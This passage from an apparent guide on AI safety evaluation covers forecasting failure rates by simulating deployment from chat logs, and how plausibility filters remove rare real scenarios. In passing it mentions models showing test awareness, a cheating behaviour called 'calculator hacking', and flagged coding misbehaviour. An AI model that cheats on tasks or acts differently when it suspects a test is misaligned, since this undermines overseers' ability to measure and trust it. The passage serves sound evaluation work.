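A builder with access to logs may not need to generate scenarios to estimate how often failures occur. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, drew ChatGPT conversations at random, cut each one off after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted the failures. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026.

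Williams and colleagues compared these forecasts with results on prompts chosen because they had caused earlier models to fail. In 13 cases, the rate of a failure later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the chosen prompts did so in seven, which is close to chance. The tested models also showed signs of test awareness at rates close to those in real traffic.

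The forecasts of exact rates were less successful. For GPT-5.4, simulation was closer in only 11 of 20 failure categories than assuming the previous model's rate, and it had no overall advantage. The largest error was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", which occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 replies instead of the predicted 1.7. Williams and colleagues mostly blame differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The conversations also came only from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and excluded business customers and anything with an attached file.

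Very rare failures are still hard to find this way. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%. At that rate, even with a perfect grader, it would take about 100,000 random conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. They therefore recommend separate stress tests for rare dangers.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card presents this forecast separately from trap tests, which deliberately give the model an opportunity to cheat. Builders outside OpenAI can use public collections of chats instead of private logs. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, forecasts based on public chats were weaker but still informative.

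### How a plausibility filter removes real cases

A reviewer who rejects implausible scenarios may also remove the rare events that a search is supposed to cover. Suppose one of the ten energy reports in the invented corpus describes two backup generators failing within an hour because a contractor put the wrong fuel in both. A reviewing model could easily reject a scenario based on this failure as implausible, even though it happened.

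The effect on a test can be large. Suppose 180 of 200 candidate scenarios describe ordinary situations and 20 describe unusual ones from real reports. The reviewer rejects 10% of the ordinary scenarios and 80% of the unusual ones. If the tested model fails 5% of the ordinary scenarios and half of the unusual ones, both before and after filtering, the filter lowers its overall failure rate from 9.5% to about 6.1%.

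| | Ordinary | Unusual | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 180 | 20 | 19 |
| After the filter | 162 | 4 | 10 |

The reviewer has kept 83% of the scenarios, which looks reasonable, but has removed eight of the ten expected failures in unusual situations. Any estimate of how often failures occur is also less reliable, because the remaining unusual scenarios may be the least demanding ones.

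Some scenarios in *Pressure Reveals Character* received lower plausibility ratings because they were deliberate attacks on the model, which are uncommon but do happen. Others might score low because the user's dialogue sounds theatrical. The reviewer should therefore judge separately whether the event could happen and whether the scenario describes it convincingly. When a scenario is generated from a report, the reviewer should see that report, which settles whether the event could happen. If the writing is the problem, the generator can rewrite the scenario without changing the event.

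A model can still classify a scenario based on a true story as a likely test, especially if the first message mentions both generators and the wrong fuel. As with the wrong-dose report, the scenario should include only what the staff knew at the time.
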